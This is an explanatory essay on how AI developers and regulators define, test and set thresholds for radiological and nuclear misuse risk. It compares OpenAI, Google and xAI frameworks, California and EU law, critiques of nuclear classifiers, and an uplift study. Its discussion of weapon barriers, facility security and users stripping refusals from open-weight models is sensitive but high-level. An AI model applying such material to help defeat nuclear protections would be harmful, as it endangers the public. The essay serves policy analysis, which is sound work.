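# Radiological and nuclear misuse as evaluation categories for AI models

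## What counts as a radiological or nuclear misuse question?

Before releasing a powerful AI model, large developers test whether it could help someone cause mass casualties, and some governments run their own tests. The tests usually group the risks as arms control does, into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Biology and chemistry have received more attention. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, suggest that the AI field has discussed nuclear weapons less partly because progress looks difficult without nuclear expertise and access to secret information.

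Radiological and nuclear weapons work differently. A radiological weapon harms people with radiation from material that is already radioactive, without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. Only certain materials, called fissile materials, can sustain such a reaction, and no nuclear weapon can be made without them.

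International law nonetheless treats the two together. According to Gregoric's *IAEA Activities in Preventing Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism*, the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, which opened for signature in 2005, covers the unlawful possession and use of radioactive material, its dispersal, nuclear explosives, and damage to nuclear facilities. That breadth makes sense in a criminal treaty but is less helpful to readers of an AI company's safety report, where "the model gave no meaningful help with radiological or nuclear threats" might refer to any of four quite different activities.

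### Four outcomes under one label

Dispersal means spreading radioactive material so that it contaminates a place or exposes people. A radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, does this without a nuclear explosion. States explored the idea before terrorists did. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, traces programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, Egypt and Iraq. Three countries tested such weapons repeatedly and then decided not to deploy them, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020). The best-known case outside government dates from 1995, when the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a package in a Moscow park, to show that the rebels could use such a device. The authorities dug up a small explosive charge with radioactive material.

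The barriers here are comparatively low. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a study requested by the US Congress, concluded that the material is more available and often less secure than weapons material, and that the work demands much less technical knowledge. The main obstacles are control over the material and the chance of detection, but control sometimes fails. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. That total includes careless disposal as well as theft and smuggling, so not every incident was part of a plot.

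Producing fissile material requires an industrial operation, and so far only states have done it. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the part that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Enrichment raises that share, a little for reactor fuel and much further for weapons. The other route is reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Nuclear Heritage's *Uranium Enrichment Factory*, a wiki page, lists fourteen countries that run enrichment plants, six of which, including Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands, have no nuclear weapons. Law and policy restrain these six, and *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a country able to enrich uranium for reactors faces no technical barrier to enriching it for bombs, only legal prohibitions.

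Anyone who is not a government would need equipment and a skilled workforce, and would struggle to hide a large plant. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly in the 1990s to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology, and failed each time. States that want to enrich uranium in secret face a different obstacle, because the IAEA checks their accounts of nuclear material and they must report exports and imports. The AI users to worry about are therefore also different for this outcome, and a test built around a lone amateur with a chatbot is weak evidence of how much the same model might help a national programme with engineers and a budget.

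Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. No terrorist group is known to have acquired one. Al Qaeda came closest to having a programme. It allegedly tried to buy weapons and material in the 1990s, and it also tried to recruit insiders and worked on its own designs. A National Academies committee regards getting enough fissile material as the most significant barrier to an improvised weapon, though skill and secrecy matter too. The committee's summary, *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), notes that states control almost all of the weapons, material and design expertise. A terrorist group would therefore need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls, or its collapse.

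The last category, theft from nuclear facilities and sabotage of them, has the longest record of actual attempts. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) reports that University of Maryland researchers count over 80 attacks on nuclear facilities since 1963, most by malicious actors rather than protesters. In August 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. No radiation escaped, but the costs were significant, and investigators never identified the culprit. States also target nuclear facilities. Russian forces attacked and occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022, and that year US prosecutors unsealed charges against four Russian officials over the hacking of a nuclear operator in Kansas.

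The barriers in this case are guards, walls and computer security. Operators arrange them in independent layers so that no single failure lets an intruder through, and they put the strictest protection around the most dangerous material. The layers are meant to detect intruders and delay them until armed help arrives. Operators also keep the details of a site's security secret, and this secrecy is the part of the defence that an AI model good at piecing information together could weaken.

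The four outcomes overlap. Theft is one way to get fissile material, and enrichment is another. Sabotage of a reactor could scatter radioactive material over a wide area with no device at all. (Whether AI should advise governments on using the arsenals they already have is a different question, about command and control and not about misuse.)

Organisations define this category differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, ran workshops with nuclear security specialists in 2025. The specialists identified theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage that severely harms people and the environment as the gravest outcomes, according to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The project focused on protecting sites rather than on weapon design because AI companies can discuss site protection without classified information. Lackner and Kara,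 who took part, add that the project also left out facilities holding strong radioactive sources, to keep its scope manageable. That choice is defensible but awkward, because the National Academies committee thinks terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon. OpenAI, by contrast, tested its o1 model on "radiological and nuclear weapons development", so a reassuring result from one of these exercises does not apply to the other.

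Questions about theft and sabotage are also hard to classify. A question about getting past a fence or into a control network may involve no nuclear physics. The Frontier Model Forum says that in this field, unlike biology or chemistry, it can be difficult to identify specialist knowledge that is harmful apart from the threat to infrastructure. A developer could just as reasonably file such a question under cybersecurity, and then the nuclear section of its safety report would not mention it.

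### The same physics in ordinary use

Most people who ask about nuclear matters have an ordinary reason. In about 2007, Gregoric, of the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security, counted 442 commercial power reactors in 31 countries and more than three million radioactive sources in use in medicine, industry and elsewhere. All of these need people who understand them. The industry is also growing. The map in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Enrichment facilities*, updated in 2026, shows several plants adding capacity, often a lot of it.

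Take the law of radioactive decay, which appears in every introductory course. If a sample starts with N₀ radioactive atoms and has a half-life of T, the number left after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × (1/2)^(t/T).

If a hospital tracer has a half-life of six hours, one sixteenth of it remains after a day, or four half-lives. A student needs this calculation for an exam, a nurse to know when a patient may go home, an archaeologist to date a bone, and a regulator to decide how long waste must stay in storage. Someone with bad intentions could use the formula just as well, but a model that refused to explain it would inconvenience all the others without keeping it from that person.

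The overlap goes beyond elementary physics. People whose job is to stop a weapons programme need some of the same knowledge that would help it. An IAEA inspector has to understand what an enrichment plant can produce to notice unexpected output. A legislator voting on an agreement that caps a country's enrichment has to know why the cap was set at that level.

Professionals are starting to use language models in this work. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, propose a method for deciding whether a model is reliable enough for use in nuclear power. Unlike a misuse tester, they want the model to know nuclear engineering and get it right.

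Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes nuclear conversations as rare but high-stakes. It also found that when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, an automatic monitor on Claude flagged ordinary conversations about that news.

Requests to a model range from harmless to dangerous. Questions about history, such as why South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons or who negotiated a treaty, are at the harmless end, and questions about policy and current affairs are close to it. Coursework questions about decay, shielding or how a reactor stays stable are more technical. Professional work, such as a safety analysis for a licence application, can be more technical still, but the person asking usually has an employer and a regulator who will check the result. The dangerous end consists of requests for practical guidance on making a weapon, obtaining material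 without authorisation, or defeating the protection of a particular site.

A harder question is not necessarily a more dangerous one. A graduate problem in reactor physics may be harder than anything a misuse tester worries about and still be harmless. Whether a question counts as misuse depends on what purpose the answer would serve and how directly, and a single message is often not enough to determine either. The hard cases lie between coursework and weapon guidance, where a user asks a question that sounds academic but wants a kind of detail that no course requires. A series of questions can also pose more risk than any one of them. The specialists whom Lackner and Kara consulted worried chiefly about a model's ability to draw conclusions from large amounts of scattered information, much of it already public.

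### Capability, safeguards, uplift and thresholds

Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss tax law. The refusal does not show whether it could answer tax questions correctly. To find out, a tester would give a tax exam to a version with the refusals removed or reduced. This is a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. A safeguard evaluation tests whether someone can get tax advice from the public version despite its refusals, filters and monitoring. A model can do well on one evaluation and badly on the other. A model with little capability may be harmless even without safeguards, but the safety of a capable model depends on them.

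Anthropic's work with the US government included both kinds. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, spent a year testing Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic and the agency then built a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign, and checked how well it sorted them. A good result for the classifier is evidence about the safeguard, but it doesn't show how much the underlying model knows.

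Published conclusions can blur the difference between a model that lacks a capability and one that refuses to use it. OpenAI said it believed the "post-mitigation" o1, the version with its safety measures in place, could not meaningfully assist in developing radiological or nuclear weapons. It added that it had used no classified information, which limited what it could assess. This conclusion leaves open whether the model lacked the capability or refused to help. The distinction matters a great deal for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the refusals and keep the capability.

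Even a proper capability score does not measure danger directly, because a person without the model still has textbooks, search engines and perhaps colleagues. Uplift is the name for the difference: how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. In a simple experiment,

uplift = success rate with the model and the usual tools − success rate with the usual tools alone.

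If a hundred statistics students attempt a hard problem set with the textbook and the internet, and half of them also have a model, the uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 30 of the 50 students without the model succeed and 40 of the 50 with it do, the rates are 60 and 80 per cent and the uplift is 20 percentage points. The model might score 95 per cent on the same problems by itself, but that score would not measure uplift. The uplift would be smaller for professors of statistics, who hardly need the help.

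People disagree about the comparison group. Some specialists in the Vienna discussions pointed out that older software could already sift large amounts of data, so Lackner and Kara leave it uncertain how much the newest models add. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones. Speed counts as uplift if it lets someone finish a task they otherwise couldn't, but an experiment with no time limit would not detect this benefit.

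Developers use such measurements to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they must add safeguards or hold the model back. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul (*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025), and new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold the companies to account. Setting the level in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the results acceptable.

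A threshold for nuclear misuse is hard to set. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers without realistic information about threats and weak points struggle to establish meaningful thresholds. A threshold also has to specify the task and who is being helped, because few people would want the same rule for twenty points of uplift to an amateur on an undergraduate problem as to a state laboratory on a problem that has held it up for years.

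## Why are these subjects ranked as high-severity, and does a dirty bomb belong with a nuclear weapon?

The label "radiological and nuclear" covers events that differ enormously in size. The United States dropped nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Estimates of the number of people killed by the end of that year range from about 110,000, in American studies from the 1940s, to about 210,000, in later work led by Japanese researchers. The true number cannot be known because the bombs destroyed many of the records, but the difference hardly matters for ranking risks. A nuclear explosion in a large city would count as a catastrophe under any definition that companies and legislatures have written.

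Dirty bombs are harder to place. No terrorist has yet set one off, so the figures come from accidents and from models.

### What dispersal has done and could do

The accident specialists cite most often happened in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in September 1987, when untrained people opened a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had abandoned. Four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns, according to the IAEA's report *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988). The agency's bulletin adds that twenty people went to hospital and that a monitoring station in a stadium screened more than 112,000 residents over the next two months. A later study of high blood pressure among the Goiânia patients puts the number with contamination on or inside their bodies at 249. Clean-up crews demolished seven homes and various other buildings and removed the topsoil from large areas, which left 3,500 cubic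 metres of radioactive waste.

Goiânia is an imperfect guide to terrorism. An attack might do more damage because it was intended, or less because the authorities would learn of it sooner. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt tried to model one in *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks on the Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach* (2007). They found that high doses would stay within a fairly small area, so even a major release would cause tens or at most hundreds of later cancers. But the economic losses from decontamination and the closure of the harbours could reach tens of billions of dollars. The total would vary greatly with how long the harbours stayed shut, which depends partly on how much leftover radiation the public will accept.

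Radioactive material goes missing fairly often, but seldom because someone plans to hurt people with it. Physics Today reports that 359 of the incidents in the IAEA's database since 1993 (nearly 8 per cent) were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use. The intent is unknown for another 24 per cent. Only 14 per cent of incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. When police seized material that could potentially be used in a weapon, they mostly found grams of it. A few seizures involved kilograms, the latest in 1994.

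The IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents for 2024, of which three were likely related to trafficking or malicious use. The trade magazine Nuclear News (2026) gives 236 for 2025, an increase the agency attributes to countries reporting older incidents late. The same article lists 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. Thieves may simply expect a device to sell well as scrap. These figures come from voluntary reports by 145 states, and nobody knows how many illegal sales succeed.

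The record therefore supports the worry that dispersing radioactive material could kill a modest number of people, cost a lot of money, and frighten many more. Documents differ on whether that counts as "severe."

### Two definitions of severe harm from one company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

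In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. It describes the older one as covering practices that go beyond the law, although the newer one sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk.

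If the modelled port attack caused losses of, say, $20 billion, that would be twenty times the 2026 figure but a small fraction of the 2025 one. A few hundred eventual cancers would also fall short of the thousands of deaths in the 2025 test. The attack would therefore meet the 2026 test but not the 2025 one, whereas a nuclear explosion in a city would meet both. The four deaths at Goiânia are below both casualty figures.

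The two tests also count different things. The 2025 definition covers economic damage in general, which would include trade lost while a port is closed. California's law, the source of the 2026 figures, counts only damage to property or loss of it. A contaminated building that nobody can use would presumably qualify, but a cancelled shipment might not. If most of the $20 billion were lost trade, lawyers could dispute whether the attack reached $1 billion. This is awkward because disruption is a large part of the harm a dirty bomb does.

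### The five criteria, and a demotion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates tracked categories, which the company monitors most closely, from research categories, which it thinks could contribute to severe harm but which do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI moved "Nuclear and Radiological" to the research list.

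OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each tracked category and tests its major new models against them. If a model reaches the High threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the next level, Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI promises to publish information about its capability evaluations for each tracked category. For a research category, it promises to develop its threat models (accounts of who might do what, and how), work on better tests, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". OpenAI said it would keep building safeguards against high-risk weapons questions and checking that its models refuse them, but the firmer commitments on capability evaluation no longer applied.

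A tracked risk must meet all five criteria below. OpenAI did not say publicly whether nuclear and radiological threats meet each one, so the last two columns are inferences from its definitions and the harm figures above.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Nuclear weapon | Dirty bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path by which frontier AI enables severe harm | Doubtful while fissile material is out of reach | Doubtful, because the path may stop short of severe harm |
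| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Very hard without secret information | Probably easier |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the company's definition | Met | Probably not met |
| Net new | An outcome that this actor could not achieve, at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | Met for a terrorist group, less clearly for a state | Hard to meet |
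| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can prevent once the event has happened | Met | Partly met |

For nuclear weapons the hardest criterion looks like measurability. OpenAI's stated reasons point that way. It says that basic information about weapon design is public, but that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is substantial and classified, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment stand in the way. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". A company that cannot study the work properly will struggle to show that its test questions track the danger. The physical barriers bear more on plausibility, since a path that runs through unobtainable material is hard to describe as one that AI enables. (How much a model could add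 in spite of that obstacle is a separate dispute.)

A dirty bomb probably wouldn't meet the severity threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It may not meet the novelty requirement either, because a group could attempt dispersal without frontier AI, as the package in the Moscow park showed in 1995. Under OpenAI's wording, the outcome could still be "net new" if a model put it within reach of a less capable person or made it much cheaper, but someone would have to demonstrate that a model does either.

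The last criterion is less clear than it looks. A dirty bomb would cause evacuation and fear immediately, but cancers would take years to appear. Crews can remove contaminated soil, though at great expense. In Goiânia, they had to demolish buildings and dig up soil, but people could go on living in the city.

OpenAI also judged that nuclear risks are likely to be "of substantially greater severity" and said it would therefore put nuclear research first. That is reasonable if a limited budget would otherwise leave neither risk properly studied. OpenAI similarly uses biological tests as the indicator for its whole biology and chemistry category, but those tests at least cover some of the laboratory skill that a chemist would need. It is much less obvious that a nuclear test can be used to assess radiological dispersal, where the material, the knowledge and the likely user are all different.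 The company could end up studying the rarer threat in depth and knowing little about the one that the National Academies committee considered more likely.

### The same reasons a year later

The 2026 document could have addressed this, since a dirty bomb might reach its lower thresholds and it lists CBRN, including radiological and nuclear threats, as a single category of systemic risk. But in it OpenAI says that it principally builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. For radiological and nuclear threats, it repeats the 2025 reasons almost word for word: classified expertise, physical barriers, legal controls, and the impossibility of full study outside a classified setting. It says it will continue to develop threat models and consult national security officials.

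Those reasons are all about nuclear weapons rather than dirty bombs. OpenAI may have good reasons for setting aside radiological threats too, perhaps because it thinks a model adds little to what a person can already find, but it does not give them in the document.

The tiers that OpenAI uses to grade CBRN risk have the same omission. A model in the lowest tier offers little advantage over a search engine or gives minor help to experts. It enters the second tier when it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat (the example is biological) or can carry out the whole production of a biological one by itself. None of the tier descriptions contains the word "nuclear" or "radiological", so it is hard to see how a model's knowledge of those subjects, however good, could place it in the second tier.

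OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had. Developers cannot take this sensible precaution where there is no threshold.

### How Google and the law draw the line

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, keeps the four letters together and separates the risks by the amount of harm. Its main threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, is for a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 introduced a lower one, the Tracked Capability Level, for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". (In Google's vocabulary "tracked" therefore marks the lesser concern, while in OpenAI's it marks the greater.)

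Google's two levels seem to suit this subject well, because a dirty bomb could fall under the lower level and an improvised nuclear weapon under the higher one without anyone having to decide whether they are the same kind of thing. At either level, Google assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and must find it acceptable before releasing the model to the public. At the higher level, it must also write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the safeguards are sufficient, and it recommends stronger protection against theft of the model.

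Google puts no number on "severe" or "significant", which weakens its thresholds. It mentions reference scenarios without describing them, so an outsider cannot tell whether any involve radioactive material. The thresholds also cover only people with low to medium resources, which leaves out national weapons programmes.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, one of which is a model giving someone expert-level help to make or release a CBRN weapon.

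The law's definition counts serious injuries, whereas OpenAI's summary of the threshold mentions only fatalities. In Goiânia at most 32 people died or suffered burns, which is under the limit, but 249 were contaminated, which is well over it if contamination counts as a serious injury, a term the Act does not define. The law also excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion could matter a good deal for a subject with a large open literature. If a model assembles a hundred scattered public facts into one clear explanation, each fact was already accessible but the explanation was not, and the law does not specify which of the two a court should consider. Because the law refers to weapons, it is also unclear whether sabotaging a reactor would count as releasing a radiological weapon, although a cyberattack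 that a model carried out without meaningful human supervision might come under a different part of the definition.

The Act mainly requires openness from large developers. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Act does not require them to test radiological and nuclear capabilities separately, or specify how to test either one.

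European policy is broader and gives no figures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists CBRN among four risks that every signatory must consider. The definition covers "attacks or accidents", and it includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. It applies to "weapons or materials", from design and acquisition through to use. Reactor sabotage and theft of radioactive material fit this definition better than California's.

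The European code also treats speed and permanence differently from OpenAI, listing them among several features that contribute to a risk being systemic, along with the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm. A harm counts as difficult to reverse if repairing it takes extraordinary effort, resources or time. The Goiânia clean-up arguably fits that description. Because the code explicitly names CBRN, a signatory cannot exclude radiological threats for lacking one of these features.

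OpenAI's 2026 framework uses California's casualty and damage figures, and its description of CBRN risk closely follows the European text.

### Should the two be separated?

One argument for separating dirty bombs from nuclear weapons is that a single threshold is hard to set for both. If a company sets it with nuclear weapons in mind, a model could become quite useful for dispersing radioactive material without coming near it. If the threshold is low enough to catch dispersal, ordinary knowledge of radiation may trigger it constantly, and crossing it will reveal little about nuclear weapons risk. Secrecy is also a serious reason for a private company to hesitate over testing for nuclear weapons design, but a weaker one for dispersal, which needs much less specialised knowledge. When the two share a category, secrecy becomes an excuse for not testing either.

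There are also decent arguments for keeping the two together. The laws name both, so a company that separated them would still be responsible for both. Much of the expertise overlaps, and a specialist in radiation or nuclear security can usefully examine a model for either threat. Users don't say which one they have in mind, and an attempt to obtain nuclear material could serve more than one purpose. Separation also carries a practical risk, because a radiological category on its own would fail a test like OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, and a company might then drop it.

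Likelihood also complicates the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dirty bomb costing $10 billion has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, and a nuclear explosion costing $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Multiplying probability by cost gives an expected loss of $100 million a year for each. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and many people would reasonably put extra weight on the event that kills a hundred thousand people. But planners who consider only the worst case will neglect the smaller, likelier attack, even where the two deserve similar effort.

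The best arrangement is probably to keep radiological and nuclear threats under one heading, with separate thresholds and separately reported results. That keeps the common expertise in one place and prevents a finding about one threat from being applied to the other. Google's two levels come closest, though they would be more useful if the company said which scenarios belong to each. OpenAI could largely achieve this by adding a radiological example to the second of its 2026 tiers, and the classification of nuclear weapons work would not prevent that.

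## How much could a model add when the material is the main obstacle?

The usual reason for thinking that AI adds little to nuclear danger is that a chatbot cannot supply uranium or plutonium. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material.
2. Governments guard the material that exists, and making more takes a plant that is expensive and hard to hide.
3. A person without material therefore cannot build a weapon, however much they know.
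4. So a model that gives people better information changes little.

The first two steps are close to the consensus. Lackner and Kara report that specialists generally regard access to material as the main bottleneck for non-state groups, and Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failures in the 1990s fit that view. The third step follows from the first. The fourth is less secure, as some simple arithmetic shows.

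Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material, and a 1 in 20 chance of building a working weapon once it has it. The overall chance is the product of the two:

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000.

If a model doubles the second chance, to 1 in 10, the overall chance rises to 1 in 10,000, an increase of 0.005 percentage points. That increase is arguably small, but it doubles the risk of an event that might kill a hundred thousand people. For a group that already had the material, the same model would have raised the chance by five percentage points.

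The example also assumes that the model doesn't affect the group's chance of getting material. If the model raised that chance to 1 in 500, the total would double as well. The four steps cover only information that helps someone build a weapon, not information that helps them get past the protection around the material.

### A reason not to test

OpenAI cited physical barriers when it moved nuclear risks to its research list, but it promised to keep studying those risks. xAI tested its Grok 4 model for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but did not test its radiological or nuclear capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a public document about the model and its tests, cited "strong existing nonproliferation and counterproliferation regimes" as grounds for considering the risk low.

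xAI gave two more specific reasons: government bodies restrict the relevant information, so a model is less likely to have trained on it, and extensive monitoring makes the materials hard to acquire. It added that its standing instructions to Grok also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, as a further layer of defence.

Both reasons are sensible for nuclear weapons. They apply much less to the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use every day, but xAI skipped the radiological tests too.

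The results that xAI did publish support the case for testing. On a set of virology problems where human experts score 22.1 per cent, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60 and 71 per cent. xAI reasonably cautions that a high score on such tests shows greater capability and not necessarily greater risk. The company could have taken the same approach to nuclear subjects, by measuring what Grok knows and then arguing that the shortage of material keeps the risk low.

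Leaving the matter to existing controls is also a problem because the officials who run the nonproliferation system depend partly on AI companies to tell them what new models can do, and companies that haven't run the tests have little to report. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, point out that AI companies usually become aware of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond. They begin with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted public access to in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software.

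### Can a model reveal secrets it never saw?

xAI's point about restricted information is also the core of a sharper criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She objects to the classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA to spot dangerous nuclear conversations. According to a short summary by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as both a magic trick and security theatre. In her view a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

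Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) had already made the general claim in *Mind the Gap*, writing that the neural networks behind current models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning the range of data they were trained on. They also called the CBRN risks hypothetical and argued that attention to them has crowded out discussion of existing military uses, above all surveillance and targeting. This complaint about priorities could be right even if models did know something about weapons.

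Anthropic's case for the classifier is mostly about timing. When it announced the project, Anthropic wrote that as models become more capable, it must closely watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. On this reasoning, a developer should have the safeguard working before the capability arrives, because testing a model and building a classifier both take time, and a company that waited for proof of danger might have no safeguard for a long time.

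This seems right as a policy, but it doesn't rebut the claim that current models have nothing to reveal. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what the government's testers found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier guards against something Claude can do now or something a later model might do. Khlaaf has a point that a safeguard can make a product sound more dangerous, and its maker more responsible, than the public evidence supports. But a classifier can be useful even when the model has no useful information to give, because it can alert the company to a user who is trying to build a weapon.

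The claim about training data is harder to defend than it was in 2024. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model can't have copied the answer, because nobody had found it. In November OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, and laboratory tests showed evidence that some of them attached to their intended targets. Khlaaf could reply that both tasks lie within the models' range because they were trained on a great deal of mathematics and biology. But they were also trained on a great deal of physics, so the claim is not very reassuring if their range is that wide.

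None of this shows that a model could design a weapon. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check a proof quickly, so a model can fail thousands of times and try again. Protein design is harder because the results have to be tested in a laboratory. About 11 per cent of OpenAI's designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. Someone without fissile material has no comparable way to learn from mistakes. Weapons states also hold decades of experimental results, and a model cannot obtain an unpublished measurement by reasoning alone. Building a weapon also takes skill in making and assembling parts, much of which nobody has written down. The 2026 results are therefore weak evidence that models are competent with weapons, but they mean that the absence of secrets from the training data no longer proves incompetence.

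Khlaaf's argument about reliability is stronger. Khlaaf describes generative AI, in the context of military uses, as a flawed technology that fabricates outputs, often with an accuracy of only 50 per cent. That figure can't apply to every task, as the proofs show, but errors compound quickly in a long project. If a job had ten independent steps and the model had an even chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it would do so about once in three. Amateurs are the most likely to depend on the model, and they would miss many of the mistakes an expert would catch.

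Many models can now search the web and read documents as they work, so they aren't limited to their training data. Documents that are harmless on their own can be sensitive when combined. Khlaaf and her colleagues make a similar argument when they warn that military capabilities may emerge from the personal data already inside commercial models. Much of that data is public or available for companies to buy, and the danger comes from combining it.

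Secrecy may matter less for nuclear weapons than xAI and Khlaaf suppose. Lackner and Kara think that a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but they consider it possible for such a group to build a crude one from public information. The US government explored this question in the 1960s with its Nth Country Experiment. If Lackner and Kara are right, a model's lack of secret information offers little protection. That supports the sceptics' main point, because it means that lack of information was never what stopped people. It also means that prevention depends almost entirely on keeping the material out of reach.

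### Where the material is easier to get

The first step of the sceptical argument does not apply to dispersal, and the second applies only in part, because many radioactive sources are kept in ordinary workplaces with far less protection than weapons material. This suggests that information matters more for dispersal.

An experiment by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights offers some support. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports that 527 people with little or no specialist training wrote plans for fictional scenarios in one of the four CBRN fields. Some had only a search engine, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. The researchers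 counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, for new plans and revised ones alike.

Only the radiological field met the test. There was no material uplift in the nuclear field, even though experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 26 per cent of cases. So a model can explain a subject very well without doing much to improve a novice's ability to plan.

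This result fits the argument about material less neatly than it seems to. The nuclear participants had to plan how to acquire and move nuclear material, but not to plan a weapon, so the experiment shows nothing about help with weapon design. It was a rough test of whether the model could help an amateur get past the material barrier, and the model helped little, if at all. But the two groups also differed in background, since the radiological group needed at least one college course that touched on radiation and the nuclear group had no minimum.

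The experts graded written plans that nobody carried out, and a plan that looks good on paper may fail as soon as its author needs something that is locked up. Before wider release, the developers retrained the model in response to the radiological results and updated its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

States are the other exception. The four steps describe someone who starts with nothing, but a government with an enrichment industry already has the equipment, the staff and some of the material. If it has no nuclear weapons, a political decision is holding it back, and a model can't do much about that. If the government decided to build them, a model might shorten the engineering work, although the state's own experts would each gain less from it than an amateur would.

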